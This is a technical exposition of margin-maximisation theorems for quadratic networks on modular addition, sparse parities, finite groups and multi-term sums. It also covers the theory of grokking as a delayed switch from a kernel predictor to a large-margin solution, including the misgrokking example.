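Because the exponent is above 1, a neuron contributes most when it puts all its energy into one frequency. If it divides its energy equally between two, its contribution falls to 2 × (1/2)^(3/2), or about 71%, of what one frequency would give. With n equal frequencies the fraction is 1/√n, which is about 17% if the neuron uses all 35 frequencies at p = 71. The exponent is 3/2 because the useful output of a neuron is a product of three coefficients, while the norm limits their squares.

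The optimum puts all the energy on one frequency, which can be any of them. Each of the three magnitudes is then √(p/6), and

β = (4 / ((p − 1)p²)) · (p/6)^(3/2) = √(2/27) / (√p (p − 1))

This is the constant in the theorem. The weights u, v and w are cosines of amplitude √(2/(3p)). The bound holds at any width, and the argument so far does not require the network to have more than one frequency.

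### A network that reaches the bound

The construction, a special case of the weights that Gromov gave earlier in 2023, starts from the target cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). With A = 2πka/p, B = 2πkb/p and C = 2πkc/p, the addition formulas give

cos(A + B − C) = cos A cos B cos C − sin A sin B cos C + sin A cos B sin C + cos A sin B sin C

Two quadratic neurons can produce any one of these products, because

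(x + y)² z − (x − y)² z = 4xyz

A sine is a cosine with a shifted phase, and all the neurons satisfy the phase condition. Each frequency has four products with two neurons each, which makes eight neurons. The total for (p − 1)/2 frequencies is 4(p − 1) neurons, which is the width in the theorem.

Within each group of eight, the squared terms cancel for every pair, not just on average. The logits then depend only on how far c is from the right answer, so all pairs have the same margin. With a single frequency, however, the wrong answers do not all have the same logit.

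The earlier table of cosines for p = 5 shows how mixing frequencies affects the margin. With k = 1 alone, the right answer has a logit of 1 (before scaling) and the wrong answers one step away on the circle of residues have 0.309, so the smallest gap is 0.691. An equal mix of both frequencies gives every wrong answer −0.25, which raises the smallest gap to 1.25. In the table below, a frequency's share is its fraction of the sum of the cubed neuron norms.

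| Share of k = 1 and k = 2 | Gap to answers one step away | Gap to answers two steps away | Average gap | Normalised margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0% | 0.691 | 1.809 | 1.25 | 0.0168 |
| 75%, 25% | 0.971 | 1.530 | 1.25 | 0.0236 |
| 50%, 50% | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.0304 |

The last column is the smallest gap times 0.0243, which is half the cube of the optimal amplitude √(2/15). Its final entry agrees with the formula for γ* at p = 5. The average gap is the same in every row because both frequencies are equally good for a single neuron. Mixing them raises only the smallest gap, which equals the average when the two frequencies have equal shares.

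The same thing happens for larger p. The sum of cos(2πkd/p) over all frequencies k from 1 to (p − 1)/2 is (p − 1)/2 when d = 0 and −1/2 for every other d. The paper's appendix gives 0 instead of −1/2 for the wrong answers, but this doesn't affect the argument, which relies only on the wrong answers being tied. An equal mix of all frequencies therefore has a dataset margin of β. No network of norm one can have a larger margin, so γ* = β.

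### Why every maximum-margin network has this form

A single certificate pair determines the form of every optimal network. Any other network of norm one with a dataset margin of γ* has an average gap of at least γ*, because the average gap is never below the dataset margin. The average gap is also at most β, which equals γ*, so it must be exactly γ*. Every non-zero neuron must therefore be optimal, with a single frequency, equal amplitudes and matching phases. All p² input pairs must also have the same margin, and on each pair all the wrong answers must tie.

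The ties also force every frequency to appear. On each pair, the logits of the network are a constant plus an extra γ* at the right answer. As a function of d, a spike of height 1 at d = 0 is

1/p + (2/p) · [cos(2πd/p) + cos(4πd/p) + … + cos((p − 1)πd/p)]

which contains all (p − 1)/2 cosines with equal amplitude. A neuron of frequency k can supply only the cosine of frequency k. Morwani and colleagues prove this with a Fourier transform in a, b and c together, in which the neuron's squared terms and its product term occupy different positions. If a frequency were missing from the network, no other neuron could fill the gap.

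Because the amplitudes are equal, each frequency must also have the same share, 2/(p − 1), of the sum of the cubed neuron norms. The number of neurons per frequency can vary, as can their norms and individual phases, as long as the unwanted terms cancel. In an optimal neuron, w has zero mean, so the neuron's contributions to the logits sum to zero over the answers. Every maximum-margin network of norm one therefore has the same logits, γ*(1 − 1/p) for the right answer and −γ*/p for each wrong answer.

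### How much margin other networks lose

At p = 71, the modulus in the paper's main experiment, the formula gives γ* = 1/(105√426) ≈ 4.6 × 10⁻⁴. The margin is small because an optimal neuron of norm one has 213 weights, none larger than about 0.1, and the useful part of its output comes from multiplying three of them together. The value is useful mainly for comparison with the margins of other networks.

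Morwani and colleagues describe one such network, which memorises the table. It has two neurons for each pair (a₀, b₀). In the first, u is 1 at a₀, v is 1 at b₀, w is 1/4 at the right answer, and all other entries are zero. The second is the same, but with the signs of v and w reversed. When both inputs match, the first neuron outputs (1 + 1)²/4 = 1 and the second outputs 0. When only one input matches, the first outputs 1/4 and the second −1/4, which cancel. The network uses 2p² neurons and, on every pair, gives the right answer a logit of 1 and every wrong answer a logit of 0.

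Like the optimal network, this one has equal margins and perfect ties, but its neurons give it a smaller normalised margin. A vector with a single non-zero entry has the same energy at every frequency, so each neuron spreads its energy as evenly as possible, which minimises the sum of z_j^(3/2). Even with u, v and w rescaled to equal lengths, the best scaling for this network, its normalised margin is only 0.385/p². At p = 71 that is about 7.6 × 10⁻⁵, a sixth of the maximum. The maximum is larger by a factor of roughly 0.71√p, so the memorising network achieves a smaller fraction of it as the table grows.

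The same formulas give the margins of networks that use only some of the frequencies. The table below assumes p = 71, eight equal neurons for each frequency used, and equal shares. Both columns show values relative to the network that uses all 35 frequencies.

| Network | Neurons | Margin under the L2,3 norm | Margin under the Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 frequencies | 280 | 100% | 100% |
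| 34 frequencies | 272 | 97% | 99% |
| 7 frequencies (1, 20, 23, 26, 30, 32, 34) | 56 | 75% | 167% |
| 1 frequency | 8 | 0.4% | 2% |
| Memorising network, rescaled | 10,082 | 17% | 3% |

A network built from pure waves can still have a small margin. Under the L2,3 norm, the single-frequency network has a far smaller margin than the memorising network, because the wrong answers next to the correct one have almost the same logit as it does.

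The theorem concludes both that each neuron has a single frequency and that the network includes every frequency, but the margin depends much more on the first conclusion. A neuron with a fraction s of its energy at its strongest frequency contributes at most √s of the optimum. In a network within 5% of the maximum margin, neurons must therefore have at least 90% of their energy at their strongest frequency, on average, when each neuron is weighted by the cube of its norm. Leaving out one frequency lowers the margin by less than 3%, so a network close to the maximum could still lack a few.

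A modest number of frequencies can separate the answers well. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) supports this with a probabilistic argument about a simplified model of trained networks. The number of frequencies only has to grow in proportion to the logarithm of the modulus for the right answer to lead, with a chosen probability, by a fixed fraction of the largest possible lead. In the paper's experiments, networks that had learned more frequencies also had larger average margins over the full dataset, whereas the theorem concerns the smallest margin.

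The Euclidean column shows how far the result depends on the norm. With seven well-chosen frequencies, the network has a margin 1.67 times that of the network with all 35, because dividing the weight among more neurons reduces the margin when the Euclidean norm is fixed. This comparison does not depend on the particular group of eight neurons. Any L2,3 maximum-margin network for p = 71 has a frequency whose neurons have the smallest sum of squared norms. Relabelling the residues turns these neurons into an equally good group for any other frequency. A network made of seven such groups, one for each frequency in the table, has a larger Euclidean margin than the original by at least the same factor. So none of the networks in the theorem has the largest Euclidean margin at p = 71, and the theorem does not explain why a quadratic network trained with ordinary weight decay would use all the frequencies.

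### From the theorem to trained networks

Edelman and colleagues argue that networks tend to approach maximum-margin solutions and that "every maximum margin solution uses Fourier features". The theorem proves the second claim for the quadratic network and the L2,3 norm. It derives the shape of the weights, the relation between the phases, the set of frequencies and the exact margin from margin maximisation, without assuming waves. Because the theory has no parameter to adjust afterwards, Morwani and colleagues could compare the predicted margin directly with the one they measured. Their quadratic networks approached the predicted margin when trained on the full table with an L2,3 penalty.

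The claim that training tends to approach the maximum margin has weaker support. The result of Wei and colleagues applies to the global minimum of a weakly penalised loss, and training may end elsewhere. Morwani and colleagues write that solutions without concentrated frequencies have a lower margin "and thus are not reached by training", but a lower margin does not imply this. In the two-weight example, gradient flow converged to a solution with half the maximum margin and could not escape. Excluding the memorising network would require showing that training leaves its neighbourhood or never arrives there, and the certificate pair contains no information about the path of training.

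The exact form also depends on the activation function. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates the theorem as a result for quadratic activations, the case in which the cosine solution is exact. The cancellation of the squared terms relies on expanding the square into three terms, and a ReLU has no such expansion. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), which follows the training of the same quadratic network, still says that a precise theoretical explanation of how Fourier features emerge is an open problem.

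## The same argument for parities, finite groups and longer sums

The proof for modular addition bounds the smallest margin by an average, splits the average into contributions from single neurons, and combines the best neurons into a network that reaches the bound. These steps make up most of the proof and do not depend on waves. Morwani and colleagues took the same steps for parities and finite groups, and *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extended them to sums of more than two numbers. The best neurons have a simple form in every case, but each theorem needs conditions, some of which fail for closely related tasks.

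### Parities

In a sparse parity task the input is a string of n bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The other n − k bits are irrelevant, but nothing in the data marks them as such. Morwani and colleagues use neurons of the form

(u·x)^k w

where u has one weight per bit and w has one entry for each of the two labels. The network has degree k + 1, so the matching norm is L2,k+1, the (k + 1)-th root of the sum over neurons of each neuron's Euclidean norm to the power k + 1. On the complete set of 2^n inputs, a network with at least 2^(k−1) neurons has a maximum margin of

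γ* = k! √(2(k + 1)^−(k+1))

In every network with this margin, each active neuron has zero weight on the irrelevant bits. Its weights on the k relevant bits all have absolute value equal to the length of w.

For k = 4, the formula gives 24 × √(2/3125) ≈ 0.607. This value comes from expanding (u·x)⁴ into products of four bits, multiplying each by the label and averaging over all inputs. The average is zero if any bit appears an odd number of times after multiplying by the label. The only product with a nonzero average is therefore x₁x₂x₃x₄, the product of the relevant bits, which occurs in 24 orders. If w has length β and points in the direction (1, −1), the neuron's average margin is 24√2 · u₁u₂u₃u₄β. At norm one, u₁, u₂, u₃, u₄ and β have squares that add up to at most 1, so their product is largest when each is 1/√5. A weight on an irrelevant bit would add to the norm without increasing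 the margin.

A single neuron of this kind is a poor classifier. Suppose its relevant weights are all positive and w favours the label +1. Of the 16 possible patterns of the relevant bits, the neuron classifies two correctly with a margin of 6.48, gives six a margin of zero, and misclassifies eight with a margin of −0.40. The average margin is 0.607. When eight neurons with different sign patterns are added together, everything except x₁x₂x₃x₄ cancels and the margin becomes 0.607 on every input. Only an equal mix of all eight patterns has this effect, so no narrower network can reach the maximum.

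The number of irrelevant bits appears in neither the margin nor the width. Both describe the solution, which can still be difficult to find. Li and colleagues describe sparse parity as notoriously hard to learn.

### Finite groups

A group is a set with an associative rule for combining two elements into a third, an identity element that changes nothing, and an inverse for every element. The residues under modular addition form a group. So do the six rearrangements of three objects, a group called S3, where ab means "first b, then a". S3 contains the identity, three swaps of two objects, and two three-cycles that move every object one place round a circle. Unlike in addition, the order matters. The task is again to predict ab from a and b, and the quadratic network stays the same except that its vectors have one entry per group element.

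Representations take over the role of waves. A representation assigns a square matrix to every element in such a way that the matrix of ab is the product of the matrices of a and b. It is irreducible if no smaller space inside the one its matrices act on is preserved by all of them. S3 has three irreducible representations:

- The trivial representation assigns the number 1 to every element.
- The sign representation assigns −1 to swaps and 1 to everything else.
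- The standard representation treats the three objects as the corners of an equilateral triangle, so that three-cycles become rotations by 120° and swaps become reflections. Its matrices are 2 × 2.

The character of a representation, written χ, is the sum of the diagonal entries of each matrix. It has the same value for all elements of the same type (a conjugacy class):

| Representation | Dimension | Identity | Swaps | Three-cycles |
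|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Standard | 2 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

Each position in the matrices gives a list of six numbers, one per group element. The three representations give 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 such lists, which are mutually orthogonal, so every weight vector is a unique linear combination of them. In modular addition the corresponding lists are cosines and sines, because the matrices are rotations. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) therefore treats each frequency as a representation. A network can score a candidate answer c by χ(abc⁻¹), where χ is a character, because χ is largest at the identity and abc⁻¹ is the identity when c = ab.

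The theorem of Morwani and colleagues covers groups whose irreducible representations are all real. (This excludes modular addition for p > 2, which needs its own theorem.) With d for the dimension of a representation and all sums running over the non-trivial ones, it requires at least 2 Σ d³ neurons and a condition on the characters:

Σ d^1.5 χ(C) < 0 for every class C other than the identity

The maximum margin under the L2,3 norm is then

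γ* = 2 / (3√(3|G|) · Σ d^2.5)

where |G| is the number of elements. In every network with this margin, each neuron uses a single non-trivial representation in all three of its vectors, and every non-trivial representation appears.

For S3, the sum in the condition is 1 × (−1) + 2.83 × 0 = −1 for swaps and 1 × 1 + 2.83 × (−1) ≈ −1.83 for three-cycles. Both sums are negative, so the condition holds. The maximum margin is 2/(3√18 × 6.66) ≈ 0.0236, and 18 neurons are enough. The next table shows why the network needs both representations. A wrong answer c is "a swap away" if abc⁻¹ is a swap. The first column gives the sign neurons' share of the sum of cubed neuron norms.

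| Share of sign neurons | Gap to answers a swap away | Gap to answers a three-cycle away | Normalised margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0185 | 0.0278 | 0.0185 |
| 15% | 0.0236 | 0.0236 | 0.0236 |
| 50% | 0.0354 | 0.0139 | 0.0139 |
| 100% | 0.0524 | 0 | 0 |

Sign neurons separate the right answer from those a swap away very cheaply, but they cannot distinguish it from those a three-cycle away.

The condition on the characters comes from the way the proof averages over wrong answers. In modular addition, all wrong answers could have equal weight. With equal weights on S3, sign neurons would have an average gap of 0.0314 and standard neurons only 0.0222, so the bound would be 0.0314, which no network reaches. Morwani and colleagues instead give each answer a swap away a weight of about 0.15 and each answer a three-cycle away a weight of about 0.27, so that both kinds of neuron have an average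 gap of 0.0236. The condition on the characters guarantees that all the weights are positive, which is needed because an average with negative weights would no longer be an upper bound on the margin.

### When the condition fails

The condition holds for the rearrangements of three, four and five objects, though only narrowly for five, where the sum for five-cycles is −0.30. For six objects the same sum is +11, so the condition fails. When this happens, Morwani and colleagues keep only some of the representations and an equal number of classes. They solve one set of linear equations for the weights on the wrong answers and another for the shares of the representations. If the solutions are non-negative and nothing left out would do better, the result is a maximum-margin network. Each neuron still uses one non-trivial representation, but only some representations appear, and only some types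 of wrong answer tie for the highest score among wrong answers.

The smallest useful example is A5, the group of 60 rearrangements of five objects made by an even number of swaps. Its non-trivial irreducible representations have dimensions 3, 3, 4 and 5. The condition fails for double swaps, where the sum is +0.79. The procedure gives 72% of the cubed norms to the two three-dimensional representations together, 28% to the four-dimensional one and none to the five-dimensional one. A network that used all four in the theorem's proportions would have a margin about 3% lower than one that used this allocation.

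The result that each neuron uses one representation is therefore more robust than the result that all representations appear. It also has a proof that doesn't use the maximum margin. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses gradient flow for the quadratic network on the complete table of any finite group, with no condition on the characters. From random starting weights, each neuron almost surely ends up with a single non-trivial irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate, if different). The directions of the weights form first, then stay fixed while the margin grows.

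### Representations in trained networks

In 2023, before the theorem existed, Chughtai and colleagues found group representations in trained networks. They trained ReLU networks and transformers on seven groups, holding back some pairs for testing. In their main network, trained on the 120 rearrangements of five objects (S5), almost all of the input weights lay in 17 of 120 possible dimensions. One belonged to the sign representation and 16 to the four-dimensional standard representation. They concluded that the network looks up the matrices of a and b, multiplies them in the hidden layer and scores each answer by a character. Keeping only the part of the logits that fits the characters of these two representations reduced the test loss by 70%.

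Chughtai's networks did not use every representation. Over 50 random seeds on S5, they most often used two, usually sign and standard, and never used the six-dimensional representation. In the maximum-margin network for S5, the six-dimensional representation would account for a third of the cubed norms and the sign representation for 0.4%. Chughtai's networks had a different activation, ordinary weight decay and an incomplete table, so the results do not contradict the theorem, but they show that its list of features does not carry over to those conditions.

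The margin also does not predict which representations these networks learn most often. S5 has two four-dimensional representations, the standard one and the standard one multiplied by the sign. Chughtai and colleagues note that the second performs better for a given weight norm, yet their networks learned it less often. In the quadratic network under the L2,3 norm, the second representation alone achieves 83% of the maximum margin, while the best mixture of the sign and standard representations achieves 78%.

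How the networks combine these features is disputed. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, reverse-engineered one-hidden-layer networks trained on five and six objects. They concluded that the networks rely on subgroups and their shifted copies, called cosets, and questioned the matrix-multiplication account. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, credit later work with reconciling the two descriptions.

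Jeong and colleagues also offer a reason why a few representations can be enough. A set of representations is faithful if the identity is the only element that all of them map to the identity matrix. The sign representation is not faithful, and they prove that a network whose inputs keep only the sign can get at most one pair in 60 right on S5. Each of the two four-dimensional representations is faithful on its own and takes up 16 dimensions. When they trained ReLU networks on 40% of the S5 table, the input weights moved towards a subspace of this kind, which is far smaller than the space all the representations would fill.

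### Sums of more than two numbers

Li and colleagues study (a₁ + … + a_k) mod p for a prime p > 2. Each neuron has one vector per input and raises the sum of the looked-up entries to the power k:

(u₁(a₁) + … + u_k(a_k))^k w

The degree is k + 1 and the norm is again L2,k+1. On the complete set of p^k inputs, with at least 2^(2k−2)(p − 1) neurons, the maximum margin is

γ* = 2 · k! / ((p − 1) · √(p^(k−1) · (2k + 2)^(k+1)))

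For k = 2 this is the earlier formula for modular addition. Each neuron again uses one frequency, the phases of the input vectors add up to the phase of w, and every frequency appears in the network. The preference for a single frequency strengthens as k grows. Splitting a neuron's energy equally between two frequencies reduces its contribution to 71% of the single-frequency value for k = 2, 50% for k = 3 and 25% for k = 5.

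The width comes from the construction. The cosine of a₁ + … + a_k − c expands into 2^k products of sines and cosines. Building each product takes 2^(k−1) neurons with different sign patterns, by the same identity that multiplies the bits in a parity. Every extra input therefore multiplies the width by four:

| Number of inputs k | Sufficient width at p = 47 | Inputs in the complete dataset |
|---|---|---|
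| 2 | 184 | 2,209 |
| 3 | 736 | 103,823 |
| 4 | 2,944 | 4,879,681 |
| 5 | 11,776 | 229,345,007 |

Li and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller width may be enough.

They proved nothing comparable for transformers. In one-layer transformers with 160 attention heads, trained on half of all sums of four numbers modulo 31, they observed two-dimensional cosine patterns in the matrices that control attention. The theorem does not cover attention, so the resemblance is only suggestive. In two-layer transformers, the delay before generalisation became less pronounced as k rose from 2 to 5. They relate this to the greater complexity of longer sums, but p also fell from 97 to 5, and they concede that their theorem cannot fully explain the result.

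### The assumptions behind the proofs

All these tasks have symmetries that turn any input into any other, such as flipping a bit or adding a constant. This is why the proofs can give every input equal weight and still find a network with equal margins everywhere. The symmetries help only if the dataset is complete. Suppose a parity dataset omitted every input in which an irrelevant bit differs from a particular relevant one. The two bits would then be interchangeable, and a neuron could increase its margin by splitting its weight equally between them, so the maximum-margin solution would use an irrelevant bit. For long sums, completeness is the least realistic assumption, since the dataset grows by a factor of p with each added variable. The proof needs it because each unwanted term lacks at least one variable, and the terms cancel only when averaged over all values of the missing variable.

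The parity proof depends most clearly on the choice of activation. With a power below k, no term contains all k relevant bits, so every neuron has an average margin of zero and no network can classify the complete dataset. The same holds for sums of k numbers. With too high a power, the maximum-margin neurons can put weight on irrelevant bits. For example, if the activation is x⁴ and the label is the product of only two bits, terms such as x₁x₂x₃² survive the averaging, and these neurons put a quarter of their squared input weight on irrelevant bits.

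For groups, the condition on the characters is indispensable only to the claim that every representation appears.

The matching norm matters in all the proofs because it lets a network combine many neurons without a norm penalty. For a parity of four bits under the Euclidean norm, the averaging argument still gives an upper bound of 0.607 on the margin, but the network with eight equal neurons has a margin of only 0.027. The proof does not determine where the maximum Euclidean margin lies between these values.

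## The view that grokking is a late switch to a large-margin solution

The theorems so far describe the solution that training may end at. In 2023 Lyu and colleagues proved a result about when training gets there. A network with large starting weights and slight weight decay first settles on a kernel predictor, a classifier that uses only the features the network had at the start. It stays there for a long time, which can be calculated in advance, and then moves comparatively quickly to a KKT point of the margin problem. If the kernel predictor generalises badly and the large-margin solution generalises well, the result is grokking.

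### Weight norm as an earlier explanation

The idea of starting from large weights came from Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, who multiplied the usual starting weights of several networks by a constant α. They also measured the losses at fixed weight norms, by rescaling the weights to the same norm after every step. Plotted against the norm, the training loss was L-shaped: high for small norms and close to zero for all larger ones. The test loss was U-shaped, with its minimum near some norm w_c. A network that starts at a norm w₀ far above w_c can fit its training data almost at once, but it generalises only after weight decay has brought the norm down. With weight decay of strength γ the norm shrinks like w₀e^(−γt), so it reaches w_c at

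t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c) / γ

Liu and colleagues checked this on 100 artificial examples labelled by a second network of the same architecture. When the starting weights were twice their usual scale, the number of steps to reach 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to the weight decay, while the number to reach 95% training accuracy did not depend on it. At half the usual scale, test accuracy rose early whatever the weight decay. Large starting weights also delayed generalisation on 1,000 handwritten digits, on film reviews and on molecules. On the film reviews with α = 6, the network fitted its training data within 100 steps and began to generalise after about 1,000. The molecule runs used no weight decay, so something else must have regularised them.

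The formula has held up better than the explanation given for it. Lyu and colleagues objected that the norm alone cannot explain why a homogeneous network generalises, since rescaling the weights leaves its predictions unchanged. Liu and colleagues had relied on a 2019 paper by Fort and Scherlis, which described a "Goldilocks zone", a range of weight norms where the loss surface has unusually favourable curvature. *Deconstructing the Goldilocks Zone of Neural Network Initialization* (2024) argues that the zone's link with the norm is a coincidence, because an initialisation of any norm can lie in the zone if the logits are divided by a suitable constant before the softmax. If the norm matters, it must do so through its effect on training.

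### How long the kernel regime lasts

Gradient flow with weight decay λ changes the weights at the rate −∇loss(θ) − λθ. Lyu and colleagues start it from αθ̄, where θ̄ is a fixed vector at which the network outputs zero on every input. If the loss gradient were negligible, only weight decay would act, and the weights would be

θ(t) = α e^(−λt) θ̄

Write s for the factor αe^(−λt). The network must also fit its data, so the actual weights are s(θ̄ + δ) for some change δ. Homogeneity and the straight-line approximation then give

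f(θ, x) = s^L f(θ̄ + δ, x) ≈ s^L ∇f(θ̄, x) · δ

where L is the network's degree. The term f(θ̄, x) has dropped out because it is zero. While s is large, a minute δ is enough to produce logits of ordinary size, so the features ∇f(θ̄, x) hardly change. Earlier analyses of the kernel regime required the weights themselves to stay near their starting values. Here the norm can fall by a large factor, and only the direction has to stay put.

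The approximation fails when s has fallen to about 1, because δ must then be about as large as θ̄ itself. Setting αe^(−λt) = 1 gives

t = (1/λ) log α

For α = 100 and λ = 10⁻⁴, this is about 46,000. Each step of gradient descent advances t by the learning rate, so at a learning rate of 0.002 the kernel regime lasts about 2.3 × 10⁷ steps. The table shows a network of degree 2 over this period. The last column gives the δ needed for a fixed output, relative to the δ needed at the end.

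| Time t | Steps | Weight scale s | Multiplier s² | Required δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 23,000 | 11.5 million | 10 | 100 | 1% |
| 34,500 | 17.3 million | 3.2 | 10 | 10% |
| 46,000 | 23 million | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Halfway through, the weights have lost 90% of their norm and the direction has still barely moved.

The first theorem shows that, for any c between 0 and 1, the network at time (1 − c)(1/λ) log α gives the same classifications, in the limit of large α, as the linear classifier with the largest Euclidean margin on the starting features. The early phase therefore maximises a margin too, but the late phase differs in that the features are free to change.

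### Why the switch is sharp

The second theorem covers the period just after. For any c > 0, there is a moment between (1/λ) log α and (1 + c)(1/λ) log α at which the direction of the weights is close to a KKT point of the full margin problem, and it gets closer as α grows. The proof has three steps:

1. When the kernel regime ends, the penalised loss (the training loss plus half of λ times the squared norm) is already tiny, of order λ up to logarithmic factors. Gradient flow never increases it.
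2. The penalised loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of its gradient. Since it has little left to lose over a period as long as (c/λ) log α, the gradient must be very small at some moment in that period.
3. A very small gradient means that the pull of the data almost cancels weight decay. The weights are then nearly a positive combination of the gradients of the individual margins. Because the loss is exponential, the examples with the smallest margins dominate this combination, as the KKT conditions require.

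The theorem does not show that the KKT point is the global maximum, or that the network stays near it afterwards.

The required δ grows like e^(Lλt), so it takes log(100)/(Lλ) to go from 1% to 100%, whatever α is, whereas the wait before the switch grows with log α. The switch therefore takes a smaller share of the run as α grows, and that share goes to zero as α tends to infinity. At realistic values it is not so small. For a network of degree 2, the growth from 1% to 100% takes half the period up to (1/λ) log α when α = 100, and a sixth when α is a million. Test accuracy can change faster than δ, because it depends only on which logit is largest, but the theorem guarantees a sharp switch only in the limit.

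### What the theorems assume

The two theorems for classification rest on these conditions:

- The network is homogeneous, and its output is twice continuously differentiable in the weights.
- Its output is zero on every input at the start.
- Training follows gradient flow.
- α tends to infinity, while λ shrinks like a fixed negative power of α.
- There are two classes, the loss on an example with margin q is e^(−q), and the starting features can separate the training data.

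Lyu and colleagues also proved a version for regression with a squared loss, where the switch comes at the same time. The late solution in this version is a KKT point of the problem of finding the smallest weights that fit every label exactly. The delay and the switch come from weight decay acting on large starting weights, and do not depend on margins as such, since this problem does not involve a margin.

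### The modular-addition runs

The runs on modular addition that motivated the theory do not meet all these conditions. The network uses the ReLU, which is not smooth, has 97 classes, and is trained with finite steps. Lyu and colleagues varied α from 1 to 100 while keeping the starting output at zero, and the jump in test accuracy came later as α rose. The jump came earlier with stronger weight decay, but above a fairly small threshold, weight decay overwhelmed the training loss and training accuracy eventually collapsed. With no weight decay, the network still generalised eventually, but far later and without a sharp transition.

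All of this agrees with the theory in direction, but the absolute times do not match. At the standard scale, α = 1, the formula gives a delay of zero, yet with λ = 10⁻⁴ and a learning rate of 0.002, test accuracy jumped only after about 10⁷ steps, a time (steps multiplied by learning rate) of about 20,000, or 2/λ. The formula leaves out a constant divided by λ, which is negligible only when log α is large. It is therefore better at predicting how the delay changes. Raising α from 1 to 100 should add about 23 million steps, doubling α should add 3.5 million, and halving λ should double the whole delay. Weight decay therefore affects the delay much more than the starting scale does.

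In the theorem, the norm also shrinks from the start. On arithmetic data with standard starting weights, Liu and colleagues saw the norm rise far above its initial value while the network memorised, then fall below that value when it generalised. Keeping the norm small throughout training almost removed the delay before generalisation. In such runs, memorisation produces the large norm, so a theorem about large starting weights applies only by analogy.

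Later work has tried to close this gap by analysing training from memorisation onwards. Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, proved that after memorisation, gradient descent effectively minimises the weight norm among weights with zero training loss, in the limit of infinitesimal learning rate and weight decay. Cross-entropy never reaches zero at finite weights, so the result does not directly apply to it. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) replaces log α with the logarithm of the ratio between the squared norms of the memorising and generalising solutions. Across 293 runs, the delay was close to inversely proportional to both weight decay and learning rate, and its correlation with the logarithm of the norm ratio was 0.91. In 15 runs on sparse parities, the norm ended higher than at memorisation and there was no delay, as the formula predicts.

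Two papers from 2026 report direct interventions on the norm but reach different conclusions. In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026), none of six runs with a frozen norm or frozen weight decay generalised, while all three unmodified runs did. The paper presents this as evidence that both are necessary. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) found that holding the norm above its usual value at generalisation delays generalisation but does not prevent it. On their account, runs that appear not to generalise were stopped too soon. Changing the norm altered the time to generalisation by a factor of about 19, while changing the learning rate altered it by a factor of about 2. If Truong and colleagues are right, the norm determines how long generalisation takes, but the network does not have to cross a threshold norm to generalise.

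### Two examples where the switch helps

The theorems about the switch do not cover test accuracy, which depends on how well each of the two solutions generalises. For modular addition, establishing this requires separate results on sample size. Lyu and colleagues also chose two simpler problems in which both solutions are known.

In the first, each input is a list of d = 100,000 values, each +1 or −1. The label is the majority vote of three of them, some with their signs reversed. There are n = 256 training examples, and the model is

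f(x) = Σ (u_j² − v_j²) x_j

This is a linear classifier whose weight on x_j is w_j = u_j² − v_j². The model is smooth, has degree 2, and initially outputs zero if every u_j and v_j starts at the same value α.

At the start, the gradients with respect to u and v are multiples of x and −x, so the kernel predictor is the ordinary linear classifier with the largest Euclidean margin. In the late phase, u and v can change separately. The way to obtain a weight w_j with the smallest parameter norm is to set one of u_j and v_j to the square root of |w_j| and the other to zero, which adds |w_j| to the squared norm. The late phase therefore favours a large margin relative to the sum of the absolute weights, which leads to classifiers that use few inputs.

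By a rough calculation, the early solution's accuracy is only one or two percentage points above chance. Because there are so many more inputs than examples, the examples are nearly perpendicular to one another, and the Euclidean solution is close to their average, with each multiplied by its label. This gives each relevant input a weight of about 0.5 in size and each irrelevant input a random weight of about 0.06. On a new example, the relevant inputs usually contribute 0.5 to the score, while the 99,997 irrelevant ones contribute noise with a standard deviation of about 20.

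In the experiment, with a starting norm of 128 and λ = 0.001, the network fitted its training data quickly, generalised poorly for a long time, and then jumped to 100% test accuracy. (A norm of 128 spread evenly over 200,000 parameters makes α about 0.29, so log α is negative and the formula again needs its missing constant.) Standard bounds suggest that on the order of k² log d examples are enough for the late solution and on the order of kd for the early one, where k = 3 is the number of relevant inputs. Ignoring constants, these are about 100 and 300,000. With the constants included, the bound on the late solution's error exceeds 1 at n = 256 and so guarantees nothing, which leaves the experiment as the only evidence at this size.

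The second problem is to fill in a multiplication table of 97 rows and columns from a random 5% of its entries. The model is the matrix UUᵀ − VVᵀ, with U and V starting at α times the identity matrix. At this starting point, each entry and its mirror image depend, to first order, on parameters that affect no other entries. Fitting one entry therefore doesn't change the others, and the kernel predictor fills every unseen entry with zero. The late phase favours matrices whose singular values have a small sum. A multiplication table suits this phase very well because it has only one non-zero singular value.

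With α = 10, λ = 10⁻⁴ and a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent minimised the training loss in about 10 steps, but the test loss dropped only after about a million. The formula gives 230,000 steps, which is about a quarter of that but the right order of magnitude. Lyu and colleagues also proved that, for this model, gradient flow from slightly randomised starting weights eventually reaches a global minimum close to the true table. The proof requires on the order of d log² d observed entries, or about 2,000 here ignoring constants, while the experiment used about 470.

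### Misgrokking

The same model that learned the majority vote can also lose a good solution. To show this, Lyu and colleagues drew a random direction w* and sampled points from a Gaussian distribution. They then moved each point 12.5 units further from the boundary perpendicular to w*. This left a gap of 25 units between the two classes along w*, so a classifier pointing in that direction has a large Euclidean margin.

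With 32 training points, the network soon reached 100% accuracy on both the training and test sets. After much longer training, test accuracy fell to nearly 50%, which Lyu and colleagues call "misgrokking".

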